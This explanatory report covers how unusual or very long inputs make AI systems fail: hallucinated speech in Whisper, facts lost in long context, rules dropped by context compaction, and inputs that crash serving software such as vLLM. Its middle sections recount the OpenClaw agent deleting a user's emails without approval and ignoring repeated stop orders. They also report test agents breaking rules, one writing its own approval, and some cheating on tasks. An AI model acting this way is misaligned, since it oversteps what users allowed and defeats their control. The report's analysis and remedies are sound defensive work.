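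Even the best result, 0 of 24, doesn't rule out occasional failures. If the one-line prompt still allowed an invented document in one call out of ten, a test of 24 calls would show none about 8% of the time. The prompt clearly helps, because the gap between 0 of 24 and 9 of 12 is far too large to be chance. But a company that handles thousands of blank messages could still get some invented documents.

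How well the remedy works may also depend on the message. Anthropic already uses a system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, but some people still got invented text there by sending "see the below" with a dash. One commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* saw it in about 70% of attempts, while another couldn't reproduce it on the site in more than 30 attempts. A third suspected that the site handled some accounts differently. Words that imply more text will follow may be harder to counteract than dashes alone, and Austin tested the remedy only on dashes.

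Austin's study has other weaknesses. One person carried it out in a day, and Opus 5, the model under study, ran the tests and drafted the analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the work and rejected two findings. That review is useful, but it doesn't replace having another researcher repeat the experiment. Austin has published every raw reply, so others can at least recheck the counts.

Anthropic had not commented publicly on the glitch when Nicholls wrote about it. Nicholls had been unable to trigger it reliably in Opus 5 since 2 August and suspected that Anthropic had changed something, although Opus 4.8 still produced the glitch. Software that uses the model can avoid the problem without such a change by checking the customer's field before adding the heading. If the field is empty, the software can ask the customer for the missing text instead of calling the model.

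### Invented speech in silent recordings

Speech-recognition programs can make a similar mistake when a recording contains silence. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, often transcribes silence as phrases such as "Thank you for watching". Whisper writes a transcript one token at a time, predicting each token from the sound and the words already written. During silence, there is little sound to guide the prediction, so words that are common in the training transcripts have more influence. OpenAI trained the first version on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with existing transcripts. The phrases Whisper produces suggest that some of those transcripts were video captions that continued after the speech had ended.

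Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often this kind of invention happened in recordings of real speech. They used 13,140 short segments from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They compared transcripts from repeated runs, because Whisper's inventions often change between runs, and checked suspicious differences by hand. This method can miss an invention that stays the same, so their count is probably too low.

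Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, about 1.4% of the total. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or made false claims about people. In one recording, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a passage about someone killing a number of people. Someone reading only the transcript would have no reason to doubt that the speaker said it.

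Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for other speakers. People with aphasia tend to pause for longer, and Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions in recordings where a larger share contained no voice. If segments fail independently, an interview of 100 segments has about an 82% chance of containing at least one invention at the higher rate and a 70% chance at the lower one.

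Whisper has a filter for silence, but invented text can get past it if the model assigns that text a high probability. The program estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. By default, it discards the text only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average logarithm of the token probabilities is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.37 per token. Suppose the program estimates a 90% probability that a segment is silent but gives each token of "Thank you for watching" a probability of 0.7. The average logarithm is about −0.36, so the phrase stays in the transcript. Stock phrases are especially likely to pass because each word makes the next one easy to predict.

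Later research has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues collected the phrases that Whisper most often invented and deleted them from its transcripts. This lowered the overall error rate, but the method can also delete a "thank you" that someone really said.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a repair to the model itself. Wang and colleagues switched off the attention heads in the text-writing part of Whisper large-v3 one at a time and found that three of the 20 accounted for more than 75% of the inventions on recordings of city noise. They then retrained those three heads on recordings without speech. Inventions on city noise fell by more than 80%, while the word error rate on a standard speech test rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. City noise differs from a pause in someone's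 speech, so the result does not establish how much the repair would help speakers with aphasia.

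## Very long inputs

An input can also cause a failure by being too long, even if every sentence in it is ordinary. People paste whole reports into a chatbot, continue one conversation for weeks, or connect an AI agent (a model that can act through other software) to a full inbox. The extra text can make the model miss a fact or follow an instruction from early in the conversation less closely. It can also trigger compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary that may leave the instruction out.

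### Missing a fact that is in the text

Developers often test how models handle long inputs by hiding one sentence, the needle, in a long text about other things, the haystack, and then asking about the needle. Recent models score almost perfectly when the question and the needle use the same words. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which makes software for searching documents, describes a harder version of this test. The researchers kept each question and needle the same and added only irrelevant text, so that any loss of accuracy would come from the longer input.

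Researchers tested whether 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, could answer a question using a "needle", a short statement of the answer hidden in essays or research papers. For example, one question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the answer in one needle was to write every week. The researchers wrote eight needles for each question, some worded much like the question and some not, and tested the models at eight text lengths and 11 needle positions. In short texts, the better models found even the needles that were worded differently from the question. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster for those needles. The needle's position made no notable difference.

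Accuracy dropped when the input contained one sentence similar to the target, such as advice from a college professor, and dropped further when it contained four. The drops were larger in longer inputs.

Another of Chroma's tests is closer to everyday use. Its 306 questions about a user's past chats each come in two versions, one with the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and one with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates, an error that does less harm than inventing a number.

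This second comparison doesn't isolate length, because the long version also contains distractors and requires the model to search. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that short, selected inputs work better, though it has published its code so others can repeat the tests.

Chroma did not investigate the mechanism, but the attention formula offers a partial explanation. Suppose the needle and each distractor are single tokens, and the needle scores 10, each distractor 9 and each unrelated token 0.

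| Other text in the window | Needle's share of the attention |
|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated tokens | 95.7% |
| 10,000 unrelated tokens | 68.8% |
| 100,000 unrelated tokens | 18.1% |
| 1,000 unrelated tokens and ten distractors | 21.2% |

In this example, ten distractors do about as much harm as 81,000 unrelated tokens. Real models have many attention heads and can score unrelated text far lower, so unrelated text may do even less harm in practice.

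*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found this pattern in five small open models. With neutral filler, four of the five stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one did up to 32,000. When the filler was replaced with statements worded like the needle, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The needle's share of the attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in lost accuracy, while length explained 2% to 8%.

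These models have at most 3 billion parameters, and 32,000 tokens is far less than a large inbox, so neutral text could still matter at greater lengths. But long inputs are rarely neutral in practice. An inbox may contain 50 emails that give several different dates for the same meeting.

Larger and newer models also lose accuracy on long inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. On one collection of tasks, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000. The longer inputs came from different tasks, which may have been harder, but all three models also became less accurate as inputs got longer on two tests with set lengths of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Unlike Chroma, the paper found that position affected accuracy, which was lowest for facts near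 the middle of the text.

### Instructions that fade in long chats

In February 2023, soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, some users reported bizarre and emotional replies. Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, according to MSPoweruser. The company then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, its notice of the change, that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns. It later raised the session limit to six turns and then eight, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*.

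Short sessions keep the system prompt close to the end of the text, but they don't help people who need a long conversation, some of whom are in distress. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

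Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described new long test conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. Since these were hard cases, the failure rate in typical long conversations should be lower.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved further, by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. ChatGPT also began to carry short notes about serious risks from one conversation to the next. All these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own products.

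The problem also affects models that work alone for hours. OpenAI says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them specifically for this helped.

In long contexts, models stop following some instructions sooner than others. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a simulated debugging session. In the second turn, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Gamage later asked for a long report and checked it against the rules. In some sessions, Gamage also added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens that the task did not need.

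With these tool descriptions present, Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed almost all the rules throughout. Failures increased with the amount of text but not with the number of turns itself. When Gamage gave two models filler of similar length instead of the tool descriptions, most or all of the effect disappeared. This again suggests that the content of the extra text matters more than its length.

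Gamage attributes the failures to attention spreading over more text, but that doesn't explain why the model keeps including required items. One possible reason is that each reply with an incident number gives the model another example to copy, much as in a repetition loop. A reply that avoids bullet points gives it no such example, while a single reply that uses them makes another list more likely. Repeating the rules in time restored compliance. The rules concerned only formatting and came from a file, so a model may follow important rules in its system prompt more reliably.

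In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested instructions with more practical consequences, such as drafting emails without sending them. They put one instruction at the start of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens and asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that followed it and one that broke it. The model chose correctly 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 46% to 51% without the instruction. When they replaced the conversation with a short summary and put the instruction right after it, the model chose correctly more than 93% of the time. So the model could follow the instruction, but the instruction had little influence when it came early in a long text. The second set-up changed both the length and the position, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

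### Summer Yue's inbox

Compaction can remove an instruction from the text altogether, as it apparently did for Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don’t action until I tell you to", as quoted by Willison (2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). Yue then gave the agent access to a real and much larger inbox, and it began to delete emails without asking.

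A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue trying to stop the agent. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, Yue told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Another comment was a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

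Yue could not stop the agent by phone and had to run to the Mac mini. HackerNoon reports that Yue stopped it by killing all the processes on the computer. By then, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails according to TechBriefly, or the entire inbox according to Fortune. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had violated the order and saved a rule to its memory requiring approval before any bulk changes to email.

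According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. That fits OpenClaw's documentation, which says the software automatically summarizes older conversation. But this is Yue's own account, and Yue was not sure of every detail. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that all the ones Yue could find were already gone, but that one might have remained.

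The lost order also doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop when told to, because Yue sent those messages after the deletions had begun. The software may have held the messages back until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and carried on.

### How a 20-token order disappears

Suppose a similar order takes up 20 tokens, the inbox contains 300,000 tokens of email, and the context window holds 200,000. If we leave out the system prompt and the agent's own output, the agent can read 199,980 tokens of email before the window is full. The order is then one ten-thousandth of the text in the window.

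The software now replaces all 200,000 tokens with a 5,000-token summary. The summary has room for 250 orders of this length, so it could keep the order in full, although the order would get only half a token if everything were shortened equally. The order disappears only if the model that writes the summary leaves it out.

The summary and the remaining 100,000 or so tokens of unread email fill just over half the window, so the agent can finish the inbox without another compaction. If the summary omitted the order, the agent won't find it in the remaining emails. A test inbox of 150,000 tokens would never have triggered compaction, so even months of success there would be no evidence that the order would remain in context after compaction.

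Real summaries can be much shorter than 5,000 tokens. In tests by Wang and colleagues, three combinations of model and prompt reduced conversations of 100,000 tokens to between about 350 and 860. Summary length hardly depended on conversation length, so in a longer session each instruction shares the same space with more text. When they compacted conversations of only 10,000 tokens, the summaries kept up to about 90% of the instructions. Compacting earlier might help, but it also means more compactions, each of which could lose something.

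### Tests of what summaries leave out

To test Yue's explanation, Wang and colleagues built an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. They instructed an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to act until told, and set compaction to start at 100,000 tokens. After compaction, messages such as "Keep going" prompted the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary had kept the order in 25 sessions and lost it in the other 75.

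| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the order | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Lost the order | 75 | 28 (37%) |

In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the original request was only for suggestions. The 100 sessions used only 20 different summaries, five times each, so they are weaker evidence than 100 sessions with different summaries would be. The experiment still shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, though it can't confirm what happened on Yue's computer.

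Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more directly whether models break rules because they have lost them. Seven models had to follow rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later received a request that would break one. None broke a rule while it was still visible, but after compaction they did so in 30% of cases. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary by hand. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when Chen put it back.

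The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in the main test, where it wrote its own summaries, but it broke the rule 53% of the time in a separate test where a DeepSeek model wrote them. The kind of rule matters too. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules by only 6. Models learn general safety rules in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, but they can learn a particular company's spending limit only from the text.

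Chen forced the models to write very short summaries, which probably increased the losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studied more realistic work with stronger models. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. Although the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints, the first summary lost about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73.

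Some of the agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain why they started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in the summary.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions between people and an agent. The summaries kept about 81% of the users' 269 instructions. They left out only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can also reread its files to recover what it was building, but an instruction to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation.

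Wang and colleagues found much larger losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of instructions on average. They inserted most of these instructions into conversations about other things, where a summarizer could easily treat them as irrelevant. But even when the instructions were part of real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in the summarizing models, since Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open ones.

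Ordinary tests of ability can miss this problem. When Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction began, the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, so a company that looks only at those scores could conclude that compaction is harmless.

### Keeping an instruction in force

For questions about a document, the simplest remedy is to give the model only the relevant parts. This doesn't help when the model has to keep following an instruction throughout a long task.

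Users can repeat the instruction, but this does not always work. When Wang and colleagues restated Yue's order right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already deleting, and eventually removed eight emails.

Asking the summarizer to preserve instructions also helps only partly. In the hardest of Wang and colleagues' settings, a prompt written for this purpose raised the share of instructions kept from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

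A more reliable approach is to pin the instruction, so that the software stores it outside the conversation and reinserts it after every compaction. In Chen's main test, pinning reduced rule-breaking from 30% to zero and added about 47 tokens. The models still completed 99% of a separate set of permitted actions, so the pinned rules did not make them refuse too much.

The software first has to recognize which sentences to pin. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list. It caught over 90% of instructions overall, but only 88% of those that restrict actions, the type Yue gave. The list also only grows, so an instruction the user later withdraws could remain on it. If Yue had later approved the deletions, the agent would have had two conflicting instructions.

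A saved rule, like the one Yue's agent wrote after the incident, protects against compaction only if the software reloads it. Chen put the same rule in different places and measured how much rule-breaking increased after compaction.

| Where the rule was | Increase in rule-breaking (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System message, which compaction left intact | 0 |
| User's instruction | 50 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
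| Output of a tool | 33 |

The memory entry did little better than an ordinary instruction because it was loaded into the conversation and became part of the text that the software summarized. A user who sees that an agent has saved a rule may therefore trust it too much.

All these remedies still depend on the model following text. The tool that deletes emails can instead enforce approval itself. The agent would submit a list of messages, and the tool would show it to the user and delete only those the user selected on a screen the agent cannot operate. Even if the agent lost the instruction completely, it could not delete anything without approval. The inbox in Wang and colleagues' experiment had no such check, so it carried out every deletion request.

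The approval check has to cover every way the agent can delete emails. Yue's agent worked by running commands on the computer, so a confirmation step in one email tool might not have stopped it. Giving the agent an account that can read emails but not delete them would block the other ways too. Users who have to confirm 200 deletions one by one may stop reading them. A single list, grouped by sender, would be easier to check.

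## Inputs that crash or stall the software around the model

The failures described so far mostly harm the person who sent the input. An odd input that stops one of the ordinary programs around the model can affect everyone who uses the service, because many users share these programs. When a user sends a message with a picture, one program may search the text for banned phrases, the tokenizer splits the text, and another program cuts the picture into pieces that the model can process. A scheduler then sets when the request gets time on the graphics processor. The faults that stop these programs are often of a kind that existed long before language models.

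### Twenty thousand spaces

On 20 July 2016, a single post took Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, offline for 34 minutes. According to the company's post-mortem, quoted in ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016), one line of the post contained about 20,000 consecutive whitespace characters. A Reddit reader traced the post to a question about joining tiles in a Breakout game, so the sender was probably a programmer who needed help, though nobody has explained the whitespace.

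The site used a regular expression, which is a pattern for finding text, to remove spaces from both ends of a line. Part of the pattern looked for a run of spaces followed by the end of the line. Suppose a line contains four spaces and then a letter. The software checks the four spaces, reaches the letter and gives up. It then starts again at the second space and checks three, then two, then one. That makes 10 checks to establish that there is nothing to remove. For *n* spaces, the total is

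*n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 2 + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

The formula works because the first and last numbers add up to *n* + 1, as do the second and the second to last, and there are *n*/2 such pairs. For 20,000 spaces, the total is 200,010,000. (The post-mortem gives 199,990,000, a slip that makes no practical difference.)

This is called quadratic growth, because the work increases with the square of the length. A run of 200 spaces needs only 20,100 checks, which a computer finishes almost instantly, so a site can handle untidy posts for years without any sign of the problem. A run 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many checks.

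The slow post was on the home page's list of questions, so the servers repeated the search every time someone opened that page. If 200 million checks take one second, 20 visits per second would keep 20 processors fully occupied. The load balancer, the program that distributes visitors among the servers, tested each server by requesting the home page. The page had become so slow that servers failed the test, and the load balancer stopped using them. This made the entire site unavailable, according to the post-mortem passage in *This Regular Expression Has Been Replaced With a Substring Function* (2016).

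The title of that blog post states the fix. A simple function can scan backward from the end of the line and stop at the first visible character, which takes at most 20,000 checks.

A badly written regular expression can also overload a service during normal traffic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had its first global outage in six years on 2 July 2019, when one regular expression in its firewall used up its servers' processing power. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on slow regular expressions, cites both outages and warns that attackers can exploit such patterns. A company that uses regular expressions to filter messages to a chatbot takes the same risk.

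### A row of dashes

Tokenizers can have the same weakness. In *Extremely slow (quadratic) tokenization speed for a sequence of dashes*, the programmer dzhulgakov timed OpenAI's Harmony software on the word "Hello" followed by an unbroken row of dashes. Hugging Face's tokenizer produced the same tokens in far less time.

| Number of dashes | Harmony (seconds) | Hugging Face (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
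| 8,192 | 0.134 | 0.003 |
| 16,384 | 0.561 | 0.006 |
| 32,768 | 2.224 | 0.014 |

Each time the row of dashes doubles in length, Harmony takes about four times as long. At that rate, a million dashes would take about 35 minutes.

The programmer suspects that the cause is very long tokens combined with a method that does not reuse its earlier work. To apply the merges within a word, a simple program searches all the pieces for the next merge, joins one pair, and then searches all the pieces again. This hardly matters for a five-letter word, but a row of dashes counts as a single word, and each merge reduces the number of pieces by only one. The program therefore searches about *n* pieces, then *n* − 1, then *n* − 2, which gives nearly the same sum as the spaces on Stack Overflow.

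A program can avoid most of this work by keeping the possible merges in a heap, a partly sorted structure with the next merge always at the top. GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* says that Hugging Face's tokenizer does this, while tiktoken, OpenAI's general tokenizer library, takes quadratic time in the worst case.

A limit on the number of tokens does not solve the problem. The gpt-oss vocabulary has a token for 64 dashes, so a row of 32,768 dashes becomes only about 512 tokens and a row of a million about 15,600, both of which would fit easily into the context window of most current models. The software also has to run the tokenizer before it can count the tokens, so the delay has already happened by the time the limit applies. In *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models*, Willison (2024) therefore recommends cutting the text to a maximum number of characters first. Willison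 was passing on a warning from another programmer, Tom MacWright, about strings of 100,000 characters. By then, a report of the problem had been open for more than a year.

Few people would send 32,768 dashes in one row. A log file might contain nearly as many, in 400 lines of 80, but the line breaks divide them into separate words. By the formula above, those lines take about 1.3 million steps, compared with 512 million for the same dashes in one row. A genetic sequence without line breaks is a more likely innocent input. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, and a tokenizer may treat them all as one word. The Harmony test covered only dashes, so the delay for such a sequence is unknown.

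*Incremental BPE Tokenization*, a 2026 conference paper by Jiang and Gong, describes an algorithm that produces the same tokens with a guaranteed limit on running time. For *n* bytes of text and a longest token of *t* bytes, the time grows at most in proportion to *n* log² *t*. If the longest token has 128 bytes, log₂ 128 is 7, so the limit is proportional to 49*n*. For 32,768 dashes, that is about 1.6 million, compared with 537 million for the simple method. These figures ignore the time each step takes, which differs between the two programs. The new algorithm is also up to about three times as fast as Hugging Face's tokenizer, so the guarantee need not slow normal use.

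### Recorded faults in vLLM

Many companies run language models with vLLM, an open-source program that handles requests from many users at once. Public databases of security flaws list several inputs that could stall or crash it.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025) describes another case of quadratic time. When a prompt contains pictures or recordings, vLLM marks each one with a placeholder, which it later replaces with a run of repeated tokens. The code for one model joined the resulting token lists inefficiently. Suppose it copies the whole list each time it adds a picture, and each picture needs 1,000 tokens. For 100 pictures, it copies 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million, to build a list of 100,000. An ordinary upload of a 100-page scanned report could cause this. The fault affected versions from 0.8.0 until it was fixed in 0.8.5, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-46560*.

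OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) describes a second fault, in which a one-pixel image crashes vLLM when it runs certain models based on a design called Idefics3. A program can store the dimensions of a colour image as height, width and number of colour channels, or it can put the channels first. For one pixel with three channels, the first order gives (1, 1, 3). In the second order, the same numbers describe a grey image one pixel high and three pixels wide, and the image-processing software used the wrong order.

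The software cuts each image into patches before the model processes it. One part of the program expected 17 patches, but another had produced 9. The first part had apparently treated the image as a square, which gives a 4 by 4 grid of patches plus one overview, while the second had treated it as three times as wide as it was high, which gives a 4 by 2 grid plus one overview. The program had no instructions for handling the mismatch, so the whole engine stopped. NVD's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the result as "complete server termination".

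One-pixel images are common, although both records call the image "specially crafted", which suggests that only an attacker would send one. Many marketing emails contain an invisible one that lets the sender track when someone opens the message. An AI agent that passes every image in an inbox to a vision model could therefore send one without the owner seeing it. In January 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) listed no known exploitation of the fault.

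The fault was present in vLLM from version 0.6.4 until it was fixed in 0.12.0. The recommended protection is to reject images below a minimum size, or to catch the error so that only the faulty request fails. Faults in vLLM also affect products that other companies build on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22773* says that the same image affects the company's AI Inference Server.

A third fault involves applications that convert images into embeddings themselves and send vLLM the resulting lists of numbers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) reports that lists of the wrong length could crash the engine, even when the model was not supposed to accept embeddings. A developer could trigger this crash by accidentally sending one model lists prepared for another.

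### Text that looks like a control token

The written forms of turn markers and other control tokens appear in model documentation, programming tutorials and bug reports. A person who asks a chatbot to explain such a document may unknowingly send control tokens.

*Token Injection*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, showed that text of this kind could crash several popular serving programs. The software found a token in a text-only message that normally accompanies a picture or video, and tried to use picture or video data that did not exist. In some programs, one request stopped the whole engine. In another, the first request left the program in a faulty state, and the second crashed it.

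The researchers blame a design in which control tokens and users' text travel in the same stream. A tokenizer can avoid the confusion by treating any control-token strings in a user's message as ordinary characters. Hugging Face's software has an option for this, but Ding and colleagues found that practically no open model used it, and that serving programs would not start with it turned on.

By the time of the talk, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the vLLM developers had fixed the problem. The makers of four other programs had not responded. Meta classed it as a fault that affects only the sender, and the developers of another program did not consider it a vulnerability. The effect on other users depends on how the service runs, because a crash on someone's own laptop interrupts only that person.

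Ding and colleagues also searched for inputs that would reveal or alter other users' conversations, and found none. They tested the programs only from the outside, so they could have missed some. Their slides print the strings that caused the crashes, so someone who asks a chatbot to summarize the talk could unknowingly send those strings to an unpatched server.

### A flight plan that stopped both systems

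The best-documented case of an innocent input disabling a major service did not involve AI. On 28 August 2023, a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the plan fully complied with international rules.

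A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Before this plan reached NATS, the European agency Eurocontrol had added extra waypoints to it, as it normally does. The NATS software then had to work out which part of the route was in UK airspace:

1. It identified a waypoint called APSOV as the place where the flight would enter.
2. It looked for the exit and considered two waypoints, SITET and ETRAT. It rejected both because they were not in the airline's original plan.
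3. It considered Deauville in France, which has the abbreviation DVL. The original plan contained a DVL, so the software accepted it.
4. That DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached the UK. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it.

The software could not continue with an impossible route, so it disconnected itself to keep false data from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup system took over, received the same plan and also disconnected, so both systems were down within about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, which cut capacity from about 800 plans per hour at busy times to about 60.

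Restarting the software did not help, because the program that supplied the flight plans kept each plan in its queue until the processing system had finished with it. The system never finished with this plan, so the program sent it again whenever the connection returned, and the system shut down again. According to NATS's investigation, the failure began at 8:32 am, but engineers did not contact the manufacturer until 12:39 pm. By 12:58, the manufacturer had told them how to isolate the plan, although nobody yet knew what was wrong with it. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 pm.

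The failure affected more than 700,000 people, some for several days, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. No safety incidents were reported, because NATS limited flights to the number its staff could handle.

### Why a backup did not help

The two systems were in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This protects against a broken part, since the same part is unlikely to break in both systems at once, but not against a bad input, which identical software will normally mishandle in the same way.

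A rough formula shows the difference. If *h* is the daily chance that one system breaks down and *b* is the daily chance that an input arrives which the software cannot handle, then with two identical systems

chance of an outage ≈ *h*² + *b*

Suppose the daily chance of a breakdown, *h*, and the daily chance of a bad input, *b*, are both one in 1,000. A single system then has an outage about once in 500 days. With a second identical system, the chance that both break down on the same day is one in a million, but a bad input still stops both, so outages still happen about once in 1,000 days. Adding more identical systems would make almost no difference.

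Different software in the backup could reduce *b*, because the two programs would be less likely to contain the same mistake. NATS does this for its radar and its radio links with aircraft. It told the inquiry that writing, connecting and checking a second program would cost a lot, and neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organization that used one for flight plans. The inquiry recommended that NATS review its policy.

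The fault went unnoticed for years while the system processed more than 15 million plans without causing a delay. The same flight had operated on other days, but by slightly different routes. NATS had anticipated the problem of duplicate waypoint names, of which there are more than 3,000 worldwide. Its design document required the software to handle them, but the manufacturer's programmers missed the requirement.

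Setting the plan aside after the first failure would have been a simpler protection. NATS and the manufacturer gave the inquiry two reasons for not doing so. Later messages can amend earlier ones, so a missing message could corrupt a flight's record. The software also could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. These are reasonable arguments for stopping when a mistake could endanger aircraft, but they do not justify giving the same plan to the backup. The manufacturer agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented this. NATS accepted in its preliminary report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that removing the message would have been better.

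There is much less reason to keep every message for a chatbot, because one user's request seldom affects another's. Large AI services run many copies of the same model, and their software may send a failed request to another copy. Retrying helps if the first copy had a hardware fault, but if the request contains a one-pixel image that crashes the engine, each retry can crash another copy.

### Do long replies delay other users?

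A reply caught in a repetition loop can occupy the server for a long time without crashing it. With older software, other users often had to wait, because the server processed requests in fixed batches and started a new batch only when every reply in the old one was complete. At 0.03 seconds per token, a batch with three replies of 100 tokens each and a fourth that looped for 10,000 tokens took 300 seconds.

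Modern servers use continuous batching, which lets the scheduler change the batch after every token. The three short replies finish after 3 seconds, and new requests take their places while the loop continues. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that long replies therefore mainly delay the person who asked for them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether very long replies delay other users by running Qwen3 8B in vLLM on one GPU, with 16 requests at a time. Some requests were prompts that an attacker had optimized to produce such replies. Even when these made up between half and three quarters of the total, other users waited only slightly longer. They report an increase of 3% to 5.7%, but also describe it as a rise from 7 to 8 seconds, which is about 14%. The time before the first token hardly changed. Innocent loops should be much rarer than these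 prompts, so the result is good evidence that one endless reply does not block everyone else.

The main experiment, however, shows the protection has limits. It measured how long ordinary users waited for the first token of a reply while one of three existing attack methods produced long outputs.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 s | 0.12 s | 1.80 s | 0.85 s |
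| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 3.46 s | 10.55 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 1.07 s | 13.29 s |

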